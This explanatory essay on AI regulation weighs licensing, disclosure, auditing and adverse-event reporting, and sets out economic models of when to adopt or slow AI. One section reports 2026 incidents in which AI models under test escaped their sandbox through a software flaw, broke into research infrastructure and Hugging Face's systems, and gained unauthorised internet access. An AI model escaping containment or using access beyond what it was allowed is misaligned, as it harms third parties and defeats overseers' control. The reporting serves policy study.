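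But this dependence would also have causes other than licensing. They note that thousands of applications already relied on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, when no licence existed. The cost of frontier training keeps most competitors out anyway.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, questioned how licences could stifle competition if governments cannot enforce them. He allowed that licensing could fail in both ways if it harmed some developers but did not stop enough of them to make anyone safer. He also thought that worries about concentration and security flaws did not address the reasons people feared extinction.

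The exception may be quite common. Laws against opiates reduce legal sales without eliminating illegal ones, and a licensing requirement could similarly stop a university while a criminal group or foreign laboratory carries on. Howard's version of the argument is consistent because he expects criminals and powerful organisations to get around the rules and everyone else to obey them.

How far both complaints apply also depends on the threshold and how long ago it was set. A new licence that covers only training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars affects few companies, and they would struggle to hide the chips and electricity. It would be fairly easy to enforce within one country and exclude few competitors who could otherwise afford to take part. If the threshold stays fixed for ten years while costs fall, it will cover thousands of small developers. The licence will then burden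 honest developers, while others can easily evade it. Raising the threshold regularly avoids much of that burden but also releases older abilities from control.

A head start of a few years might be worth having if defenders use it well. For hacking, the head start may be shorter, since Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with its closed rival in about five months, though there was no international licensing system to slow it.

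### Can developing a model cause harm?

Howard argues for leaving development alone because models are mathematical functions that turn some numbers into others, and can affect the world only when someone connects them to something. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He still wants developers to think about ethics, but sees no need to ensure safety during development.

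Anderljung and colleagues had already argued for rules before release because a model could be stolen or used inside the company while still unreleased. Protection has to be in place before a theft, while the model is still under development, even though the harm comes from the thief's use, as Howard could point out. Howard expects theft to be common. By 2025, protecting model parameters had become a standard promise, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in eleven developers' policies.

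Howard's warning about the power of insiders applies to use inside the company, since insiders could misuse a model that no customer has seen. OpenAI also recognises a risk before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

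The incidents of 2026 are harder for Howard to explain. Developers now train and test models partly on tasks that use real software, often in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them from reaching anything outside it. During internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software for fetching code packages. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but it says nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. It had not planned to release the research prototype involved.

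Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access. Later in the year, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company briefly halted its most advanced training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since stopped giving frontier models internet access during training.

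Howard's best defence is that these were cases of use, because OpenAI had connected its models to software that could act, and he says the danger begins there. This is consistent with his definition, but it means that much of a laboratory's development work counts as use. The harm to Hugging Face also occurred before any customer could have disclosed a deployment or any regulator could have audited one.

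The incidents also give some support to his distrust of closed laboratories, since keeping the parameters secret did not prevent the break-ins. Congressman Ted Lieu, in an interview his office posted in August 2026, cited unauthorised hacking by closed models as a reason to pass a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their models down.

A law on use could require laboratories to isolate models during tests, protect the parameters and report any escape. The laboratories would not need a licence to start training, but regulators would supervise part of the development that Howard wanted to leave unregulated.

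## The case for requiring openness now without requiring permission

Other critics of the pause letter wanted rules that would immediately require companies to disclose what they were building and what went wrong with it, but would let them continue development without a regulator's consent. Many of them thought governments did not yet know enough to decide which models to allow.

### Harms that had already arrived

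The pause letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", a term mocking language models for stringing likely words together without understanding them. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter worried about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing. They accused AI companies of exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

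Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to ensure that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media. Companies would have to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and would be accountable for their products' output. The group also wanted artists, gig workers, content moderators and migrants facing automated border checks to have a say in the rules, since executives and academics had interests of their own.

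A legislator can support these duties without deciding whether AI might escape human control. An artist could use a list of training data to find out whether a company had copied her work. But a moderator could learn nothing about her pay from that list, and a government could learn little about whether the model can break into a network. A disclosure law that covered only the harms seen in 2023 would not have covered the hacking abilities that models had in 2026.

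### Reports on how people use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in June 2023. The same month, they proposed an alternative in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They began by noting that nobody outside the companies knew, for example, how many people used chatbots to diagnose themselves or how often the answers were wrong. They wrote that the debate about AI's harms was "happening in a data vacuum".

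Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to publish figures on harmful output, as social media companies already did for harmful content. A company would define each type of harmful output, explain how it looks for that type and report how often it occurred. It would also describe its safeguards and how well they worked. The reports would cover deliberate abuse, such as fake sexual images of real people, and mistakes that users trust, such as bad legal advice. They would also cover harmful material that nobody requested, such as the nude images that the avatar app Lensa had produced of women who uploaded ordinary selfies.

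A company can estimate these rates from a small sample. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's medical answers are dangerously wrong. Checking 10,000 randomly chosen answers would usually give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate, even if the chatbot gives many millions of answers. Software could pick out the medical conversations, and experts could then judge the advice.

Sampling works much less well for rare, severe harms. If one conversation in ten million helps somebody make a weapon, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it. Automated searches might find it if the company knows what to look for. Reporting also has a gap for open-weight models, because nobody can count what people do with them on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor expected most people to use such models through online services, which could report instead, but a determined criminal has good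 reason to avoid those services.

Their proposal complements the visibility measures that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. Tests before release can uncover a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, while usage reports show what happens when millions of people rely on a model for things its developer never tested.

### What four kinds of rule can do

The most detailed argument for starting with information is in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), written by eleven lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford. They asked whether each popular proposal would reduce the harm in question, whether the necessary technical methods existed and whether a government could run it. They worried especially about staffing, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went to work for the government.

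Guha and colleagues used the risk of biological weapons to show how a rule can target the wrong thing. A widely reported exercise had found that chatbots could point students towards pandemic viruses and ways of obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia and suggested that inspecting laboratories might do more good than restricting language models. Models have improved since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia is dated, but the advice about laboratories still makes sense because a would-be attacker needs materials wherever the instructions come from.

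**Disclosure**, or informing the public, is cheap to introduce because companies gather the information themselves, and it needs less political agreement than a ban. A legislature that cannot agree on whether police should use facial recognition may still agree that police should disclose when they use it. But the public must be able to understand the information, act on it and check it. People often have no way to check American food labels, which Howard had suggested as a model for AI. Federal agencies stopped checking random samples, and government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

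Guha and colleagues also thought test results would usually be more useful than the lists of training data that Gebru and colleagues wanted. Meta's Galactica model, for example, produced false science even though it was trained on carefully selected scientific text, so knowing what was in its training data would not have warned anyone of the problem.

**Registration** gives information to the government, which may keep it private. Officials can then see which models exist, whom to call when something goes wrong, and whether separate complaints concern the same model. They still have to decide which models must be registered, check what companies submit and penalise those that submit nothing. American regulators have struggled with this kind of enforcement in medicine, where almost 55% of the clinical trials in one sample broke federal rules on reporting results. Officials could impose fines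 of thousands of dollars a day for late reports, but avoided doing so.

Licensing can keep a dangerous product off the market, and some studies of health professions found that it improved the quality of care. It is also the most demanding option for the regulator. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so a government can license AI that has a defined job, but a general-purpose model has no single job to be tested on. Developers also update their models often, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a fresh licence. The FDA's median review time for a standard drug application was 10.1 months in 2018, and a frontier model may be out of date after a review that long.

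Auditing lets an outsider check a developer's claims. The auditor needs a clear standard, access to the system and independence from the company, and all three can be hard to get. Even with written rules, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to record a major violation. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit but showed the audit only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. In randomised trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid by the government rather than by the company they were inspecting.

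Guha and colleagues preferred to start with adverse-event reporting, in which companies and others tell an agency when an AI system causes harm or behaves dangerously. Regulators of medicines and aviation already run such schemes. The agency needs relatively little technical expertise to start, and can pass a report to whichever regulator already covers the problem, or discover that none does. The agency also learns about dangers that rule-writers did not anticipate.

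However, a company can't report an event it hasn't noticed. Anthropic discovered its own models' unauthorised access only when OpenAI's breach prompted it to check. A reporting duty would work better if it also required companies to look for such events.

Guha and colleagues favoured having private auditors check what companies say, under government supervision. Their model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. It expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, a rate some critics blame on weak penalties. The figure reflects poorly on private auditing, but nobody would know it without the inspections. With a similar system for AI, the government would not have to test every model itself, though it would still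 need enough experts to recognise a bad audit.

### Gather evidence, then decide

A government that does not understand a danger may choose the wrong rule, and the companies that understand it best have reasons to keep quiet. Requiring them to share what they know is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, an earlier policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), advised governments to understand AI's risks better before rushing into rules that might not work, but it still supported mandatory reporting immediately.

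California took up this reasoning after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have imposed strict mandates on advanced AI systems, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, including several of Guha's co-authors, to propose a way forward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with Bommasani and Singer as lead writers (2025), informed SB 53, the disclosure law California passed later that year.

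The experts' motto was "trust but verify". They recommended transparency, adverse-event reporting and thresholds that lawmakers can adapt as they learn more, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). They drew on historical cases and simulations as well as recorded harms, so gathering this kind of evidence does not require a disaster. They did not advise waiting to legislate and, CDO Magazine reports, warned that inaction could lock in unsafe norms.

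The plan depends on what lawmakers do with the evidence. They could collect reports for years and never agree that the reports justify stricter rules. One remedy, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to decide in advance which AI abilities would trigger stricter requirements. Lawmakers could combine this with disclosure, but they would have to settle some of the hard questions early, when they know least.

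### Knowing about a danger and stopping it

Under a law that requires only disclosure, a developer could report that its model helps people make weapons and legally release it the same day. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* argues that disclosure laws often achieve little without a funded agency, independent audits and heavy fines, including for the executives responsible.

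Supporters can answer that public disclosure changes what companies do. AI Disclosures Project (2025) points to American securities law, which has required companies to report important risks to investors since the 1930s, and calls it one of the few proven checks on corporate behaviour. Guha and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison. Investors have analysts to interpret the reports, can sell their shares and can sue over false statements. Someone harmed by a stranger's use of AI did not choose the product and cannot protect herself by switching products.

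In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised the more basic objection that good evidence of a catastrophe may come only with the catastrophe. They argued that setting the standard of proof too high makes governments neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. But they also thought AI regulation should first help people find and study risks. They are therefore close to the California experts on what to do first, but disagree with them about how much proof a government should demand before going further.

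The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks did provide useful early evidence about hacking. Such tests are harder to design for a model that might hide its intentions, or for a slow loss of human control, so the objection is stronger in those cases.

### When disclosure turns into permission

People who want fewer rules worry that a duty to disclose information will grow into a duty to get permission. Registration, for example, becomes licensing once officials can reject a developer's form. Guha and colleagues noted that a disclosure rule can also work as a licence, or even a ban, if few developers can afford to comply or if it demands something nobody can produce. If a company had to explain exactly how its model reaches each answer, it might have to abandon its most capable models, because researchers do not understand them well enough.

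Even a voluntary scheme can drift this way, as the American executive order of June 2026 did within weeks. The Hoover Institution notes that President Trump had already withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

But the order gave officials access to models before release, when a company is keen to launch and has the most to lose from a delay. Duties that begin on release day give officials much less leverage, but they come too late if an open-weight model is dangerous. To provide early warning without a veto, a law would have to set the length of any review and let the developer release the model when the review ends, unless the government can show a court why it should not.

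## When is it better to wait? What economic models say about timing

Any rule that makes a developer wait also delays whatever benefits the technology would have brought. The value of waiting depends largely on what people learn in the meantime. The 2023 letter was based on the assumption that laboratories and outside experts could use six months to work out how to make larger models safe. But if a technology's harms appear only once people use it, a government that delays its release may learn little by waiting.

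Economists have built simple models of this choice. The models are useful for showing which assumptions lead to which advice. They cannot show how dangerous AI is, because economists have to assume a probability of harm.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model that favours adopting a new technology slowly. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

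Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Suppose the probability is 20%, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that one is coming falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. It falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. This is a form of lab learning, which means finding out about harms through time, testing and research, without wide use.

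A government that wanted the best for society would switch a sector to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from switching too soon. It multiplies the probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would then arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η). The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output. The damage each year is d times Qₙ. People discount the future at rate ρ, and the two technologies improve at rates gₙ and gₒ. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g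 into a present value.

As years pass without harm, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so every sector eventually meets the condition for switching. The sectors with the least potential for damage switch first.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and people discount the future at 4% a year. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. Consider a sector where the yearly damage would be twice its output. After 30 years without damage, switching to the new technology would raise the sector's yearly output by about 20%. The expected loss is 18% of the old output, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times its output, the expected loss is 29%,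 and the sector should wait.

### When faster progress means slower adoption

When a new technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. If it improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, it is 72% better than the old one after 30 years, and the sector in the first example would gain 0.72 a year by switching. But the sector's expected loss rises to 1.20, so it should now wait. At this faster growth rate, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

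Faster improvement in AI can strengthen the case for waiting, for two reasons. First, more capable AI can do more harm when someone misuses it. Second, when the technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead. A short delay then gives up little of that value, while irreversible damage lasts as long as the benefits would have. When the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate (ρ − gₙ) shrinks from 1.4% to 0.2%, each unit of yearly damage counts about seven times as much in the adoption condition.

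This result is fragile because 3.8% is so close to 4%. With a 6% discount rate and everything else unchanged, the faster technology should reach every sector in about 24 years and the slower one in about 31, which is the usual order. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that the effect reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. The argument supports slowing a fast-improving technology only if it can do large, permanent harm and its benefits lie mostly in the distant future.

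### Why companies switch too soon

A company decides the same way the government does, but counts only the damage it will bear itself. Suppose the damage would be four times a sector's output and the company would bear half of it. At the slower growth rate, the company would switch after about 29 years, although waiting about 40 would be best for society.

Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt the technology.

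Acemoglu and Lensman's preferred remedy is a tax on using the new technology, equal to the expected damage that the company ignores. The tax should differ between sectors, so officials would need detailed information about each one. A simpler rule lets less dangerous sectors use the technology freely and bars the most dangerous ones until a set date. They show that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation, and they compare it to the European Union's stricter requirements for high-risk uses of AI. This remedy holds back particular uses, so it is closer to Howard's proposal than to the pause letter, which their paper mentions in its first paragraph.

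The analysis covers only measures that apply before a disaster. In theory, taxing the damage afterwards would give companies the same reason for caution. But companies might not believe that a government would impose the tax, because by then the sectors that could switch back would already have done so and the tax would no longer change anyone's choice.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that even an early tax would work, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each one expects. They recommend that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

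### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questioned whether society learns about AI at the same rate when nobody uses it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), he assumes that people discover AI's harms only by using it, which he calls learning by doing.

His model has two periods. In the first, the government chooses a level of AI adoption, x, from zero (no adoption) to one (full adoption). If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is also x, so more adoption makes discovery more likely.

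Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of b = 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of d = 3. The probability of harm is μ, and anything in the second period counts for δ = 0.9 of its value today.

If nobody could learn anything, full adoption would be worth b − μd, or 1 − 3μ, in each period, so the government should adopt if μ, the probability of harm, is below b/d, which is about 0.33.

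Now suppose that people learn by doing and can reverse their adoption. Full adoption still earns b − μd in the first period, and it also reveals the truth. If AI is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − μ, society enjoys the benefit again in the second period. If AI is harmful, the government withdraws it and the second period is worth zero. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the threshold at about 0.90, but the paper's payoffs imply a plus sign. At a probability of 0.4, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second, so the experiment is worth doing.

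If adoption is irreversible, finding out about a harm is less useful because the harm continues wherever people already use AI. Suppose the government allows a level x in the first period and full adoption in the second unless harm appears. The total is then

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is the expected value of adopting x now and everything later. The second part is the value of learning. AI is harmful with probability μ, and people discover this with probability x. If they do, the 1 − x that has not yet adopted avoids a net loss of d − b. Learning adds nothing at x = 0, because nobody discovers the harm, or at x = 1, because nothing is left to protect.

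Full adoption is best only if the last increment of adoption is worthwhile, which requires b − μd to be at least δμ(d − b). The probability μ can therefore be at most b/[d + δ(d − b)], which is 1/4.8, or about 0.21. Above that, partial adoption is best until μ reaches about 0.375. At higher values, even the best partial adoption has a negative expected value, so the government should not adopt at all.

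| Probability of harm | First-period adoption without learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Full | Full | Full |
| 0.30 | Full | Full | About 59% |
| 0.35 | None | Full | About 46% |
| 0.40 | None | Full | None |
| 0.60 | None | None | None |

At a probability of 0.4, the best choice is full adoption if people can reverse it and no adoption if they cannot. Two officials who agree on the benefits and dangers of AI could therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about whether its use can be reversed.

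Gans summarises how the ability to learn changes first-period adoption. An optimist is someone who would adopt even without learning, which in this example means anyone who puts the probability of harm below 0.33.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

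These are tendencies. An optimist who thinks harm very unlikely would still adopt fully, and a strong pessimist would still adopt nothing.

Learning from lab research does not affect first-period adoption when adoption is reversible, because the results arrive whether or not anyone uses AI. But when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of those results gives an optimist a reason to wait. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3 and researchers have a 50% chance of detecting a real harm before the second period. Adopting fully at once is then worth 0.19 over the two periods, while waiting for the result is worth 0.36.

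Good testing can also lead to more adoption later. If the probability of harm is 0.4, learning by doing cannot justify any irreversible adoption. But if researchers have the same 50% chance of detecting harm, waiting one period and then adopting if they find nothing has an expected value of 0.18. People who want society to benefit from AI therefore have good reason to pay for better tests.

### Which harms can a laboratory find?

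A pause is useful only to the extent that people learn something during it. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when a product behaves in much the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as many medicines and physical products do, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A short study might find that chatbots make students lazy but miss the benefits of personal tutoring years later, and so delay a useful product. It might also lead to the approval of a social media algorithm whose harm appears only once everyone uses it.

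Hacking is different because researchers can test for it on simulated networks before a model's release. So neither assumption about learning suits all of AI. A sensible rule might require testing for hacking before release and careful monitoring of effects on schools after release.

Gans's example also assumes that society can bear the damage while it learns. Full adoption at a probability of 0.4 means accepting a 40% chance of damage three times the benefit. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, the threshold for reversible adoption would fall from 0.49 to about 0.02. Learning by doing would still justify some extra risk, but very little. If the first sign of harm were a pandemic, withdrawing the model would not undo it.

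The model also understates what a small trial can reveal, because it gives only a one-in-ten chance of discovering a harm when a tenth of possible users adopt AI. In practice, a small sample can reveal a common error without exposing everyone to it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small experiments as an alternative to a pause, while the damage can still be limited. These are fairly close to the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose.

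A government can also reduce the damage from bad outcomes. Gans suggests preparing ways to limit harm and funding several AI designs, so that there is an alternative if the main one proves dangerous. He also proposes a digital library with tamper-proof timestamps to help expose forged historical records. Measures like these are useful even if a government has not decided how quickly AI should be adopted.

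### Adoption is not the same as training

Both models are limited mainly because they concern adoption, while many of the 2023 proposals concerned training. Gans quotes the pause letter but describes it as a call to pause adoption. People could have kept using GPT-4, and learning from it, during the six-month pause. The pause would have delayed what they could learn from using larger models.

A limit on adoption also would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased models from breaking into Hugging Face. But a company can still decide not to release a model it has trained, so training is usually easier to reverse than mass use.

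The difference between reversible and irreversible adoption matters for how companies release models. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, although people may have come to depend on it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. By Gans's reasoning, the same estimate of danger could justify offering a model through a company's website but not publishing its weights.

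*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) comes closer to the 2023 proposals because it models development as well as deployment. In the model, a company cannot undo an advance in a technology once it has made it. The company learns both by advancing and by waiting, and it may know more than the government. The company also takes more risk than society would like, because it gains more than others if the technology succeeds or suffers less if the technology fails.

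Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can advance in each period. The government sets the cap at the pace it would itself choose given what it knows, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The company may go more slowly. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying or sees value in keeping its options open. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, society also benefits from the company's caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule does better in the worst case, given the government's uncertainty about what the company knows and wants. Under a further technical condition, the speed limit is also the only worst-case optimal rule that the government would never have reason to abandon later.

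A fixed six-month pause does not adapt in this way. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 proposal looks "premature" in hindsight, since more powerful AI models have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. That is a reasonable judgement of how things turned out, but a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking, especially when advances are irreversible in their own model. They leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it, and their model includes only one company.

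### How fast would competing laboratories go?

Several models from 2026 deal with the speed of AI development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan examines a possible future period in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. The period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% probability that people permanently lose control of AI.

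These numbers are judgements, and many experts would put the risk far lower. In a companion paper, Li Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher estimated 5% to 10%. The models are therefore better for understanding how speed and safety affect each other than for predicting a catastrophe.

Each step to a more capable model adds danger, and so does each month that a capable model is in use. Slowing down does not remove the steps and adds months of exposure, but it gives safety researchers more time. If their research achieved nothing, slowing down would only increase the risk. Li Gan assumes that each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger.

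| Li Gan's scenario | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three competing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| No commercial reward for being ahead | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three laboratories | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

The laboratories race because each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates but keeps all the advantages of finishing early. Each of three equal competitors has a one-in-three chance of commercial leadership, and getting a year ahead raises that chance to 55%. With four or five laboratories, the period shortens to 14.6 months and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81%.

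But Li Gan chose the strength of competition to make the model produce the 18-month race, so the model cannot show that competition is what drives real companies. The 69-month length maximises the laboratories' combined value without counting the benefits to customers or the losses of everyone else, so it is not a recommendation for society.

In this model, requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect, because laboratories respond by racing harder. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Li Gan applies this result to a September 2026 accord between the White House and six large companies, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Restraint by a single laboratory also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

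Publishing every research finding immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule would, because no laboratory could get ahead of the others. This is a possible advantage of openness that Howard did not rely on. But publishing would slow the race only if the laboratories withheld nothing, and the model leaves out foreign companies that would read the same findings.

### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

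A government might want to promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling. To keep foreign rivals from catching up, it might also want to promise that no advance will arrive more than a year late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

In the same scenario, the final and most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Li Gan assumes, no rule could make the model safe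 enough within those 30 months.

One plan would work if productivity were at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory would use all its computing power for safety research for a year, then start developing more capable models on the original schedule. By then its computing power would have quadrupled, so development would take an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest would go to safety. With productivity at 69% of the assumed level, the probability of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

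Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a government has no firm basis today for promising both a ceiling on that risk and a deadline for ending the delay. Waiting until the risk fell below the ceiling might take years, and the risk might still be high if the government ended the delay at the deadline instead.

Developers could do more safety work without slowing development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers shifting computing power from customers to safety work while leaving the research schedule unchanged. In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months. Safety work could therefore delay some of the public's benefits from AI even when research does not slow down.

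The result also depends on whether firms can see what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and both would lose everything in a disaster. When the risk is low, they cannot sustain an agreement to go slowly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a risk so high that each firm would want to stop if its rival did too. If the firms cannot reliably observe each other, each may continue in the hope that the other gives up first. Better information about what each firm is developing could help them stop, even without a law ordering them to.

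## How much do early rules slow innovation?

Economic models of when to regulate assume that delaying a technology causes losses, but they don't measure those losses. Almost no government has required a developer to get permission for a frontier model, so most of the measured evidence comes from other fields, particularly data protection and medical devices. Early rules in those fields have sometimes reduced innovation a great deal, especially among small firms and in new kinds of products. This evidence is a poorer guide to how rules would affect a few AI companies that each spend billions of dollars.

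### What Europe's data-protection law cost

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. A company that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever it has its headquarters, needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and must delete the data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The law is pre-emptive because these duties apply before anyone has misused the data.

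*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) gives a widely quoted estimate of the GDPR's cost, based on nearly 700,000 firms with patents in 61 countries. It measures exposure by the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU in 2010, then compares more and less exposed firms before and after 2018. Profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at exposed firms. The fall in profits was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones such as Google and Microsoft had no significant loss.

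That was a working paper, and the published version reports much smaller effects. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, left out EU companies, whose results might reflect other events in Europe. They also counted only sales to consumers, since a data-protection law matters little to a firm selling machine parts to a factory. Across 276,638 firms in 31 countries, they found no significant effect on average profits or sales. Highly exposed technology firms lost 2.1% of their profits, but their sales held up. One-off expenses at these firms rose by more than 20% while operating costs barely changed, which suggests they were mainly paying to adapt their systems.

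The loss of profit had faded by 2019, although there is little data for that year. Frey and Presidente warn that something other than GDPR might explain it. They found signs that smaller firms bore more of the burden, but the database includes too few small firms to confirm this.

The effect was larger in the market for phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of use, so their users lost little. The fall in new apps was a more serious loss, because developers can rarely tell in advance which apps will succeed, and fewer launches therefore mean fewer successes. The number of new apps that reached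 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would get about a third less value from the app market.

GDPR may not have caused all of this. The law protects European users of any app, so the researchers could not find an unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the following year, 42% of apps made in the EU disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps made in six distant countries, including India and Japan. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) points to another cause. Google had begun its first large removal of outdated apps, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

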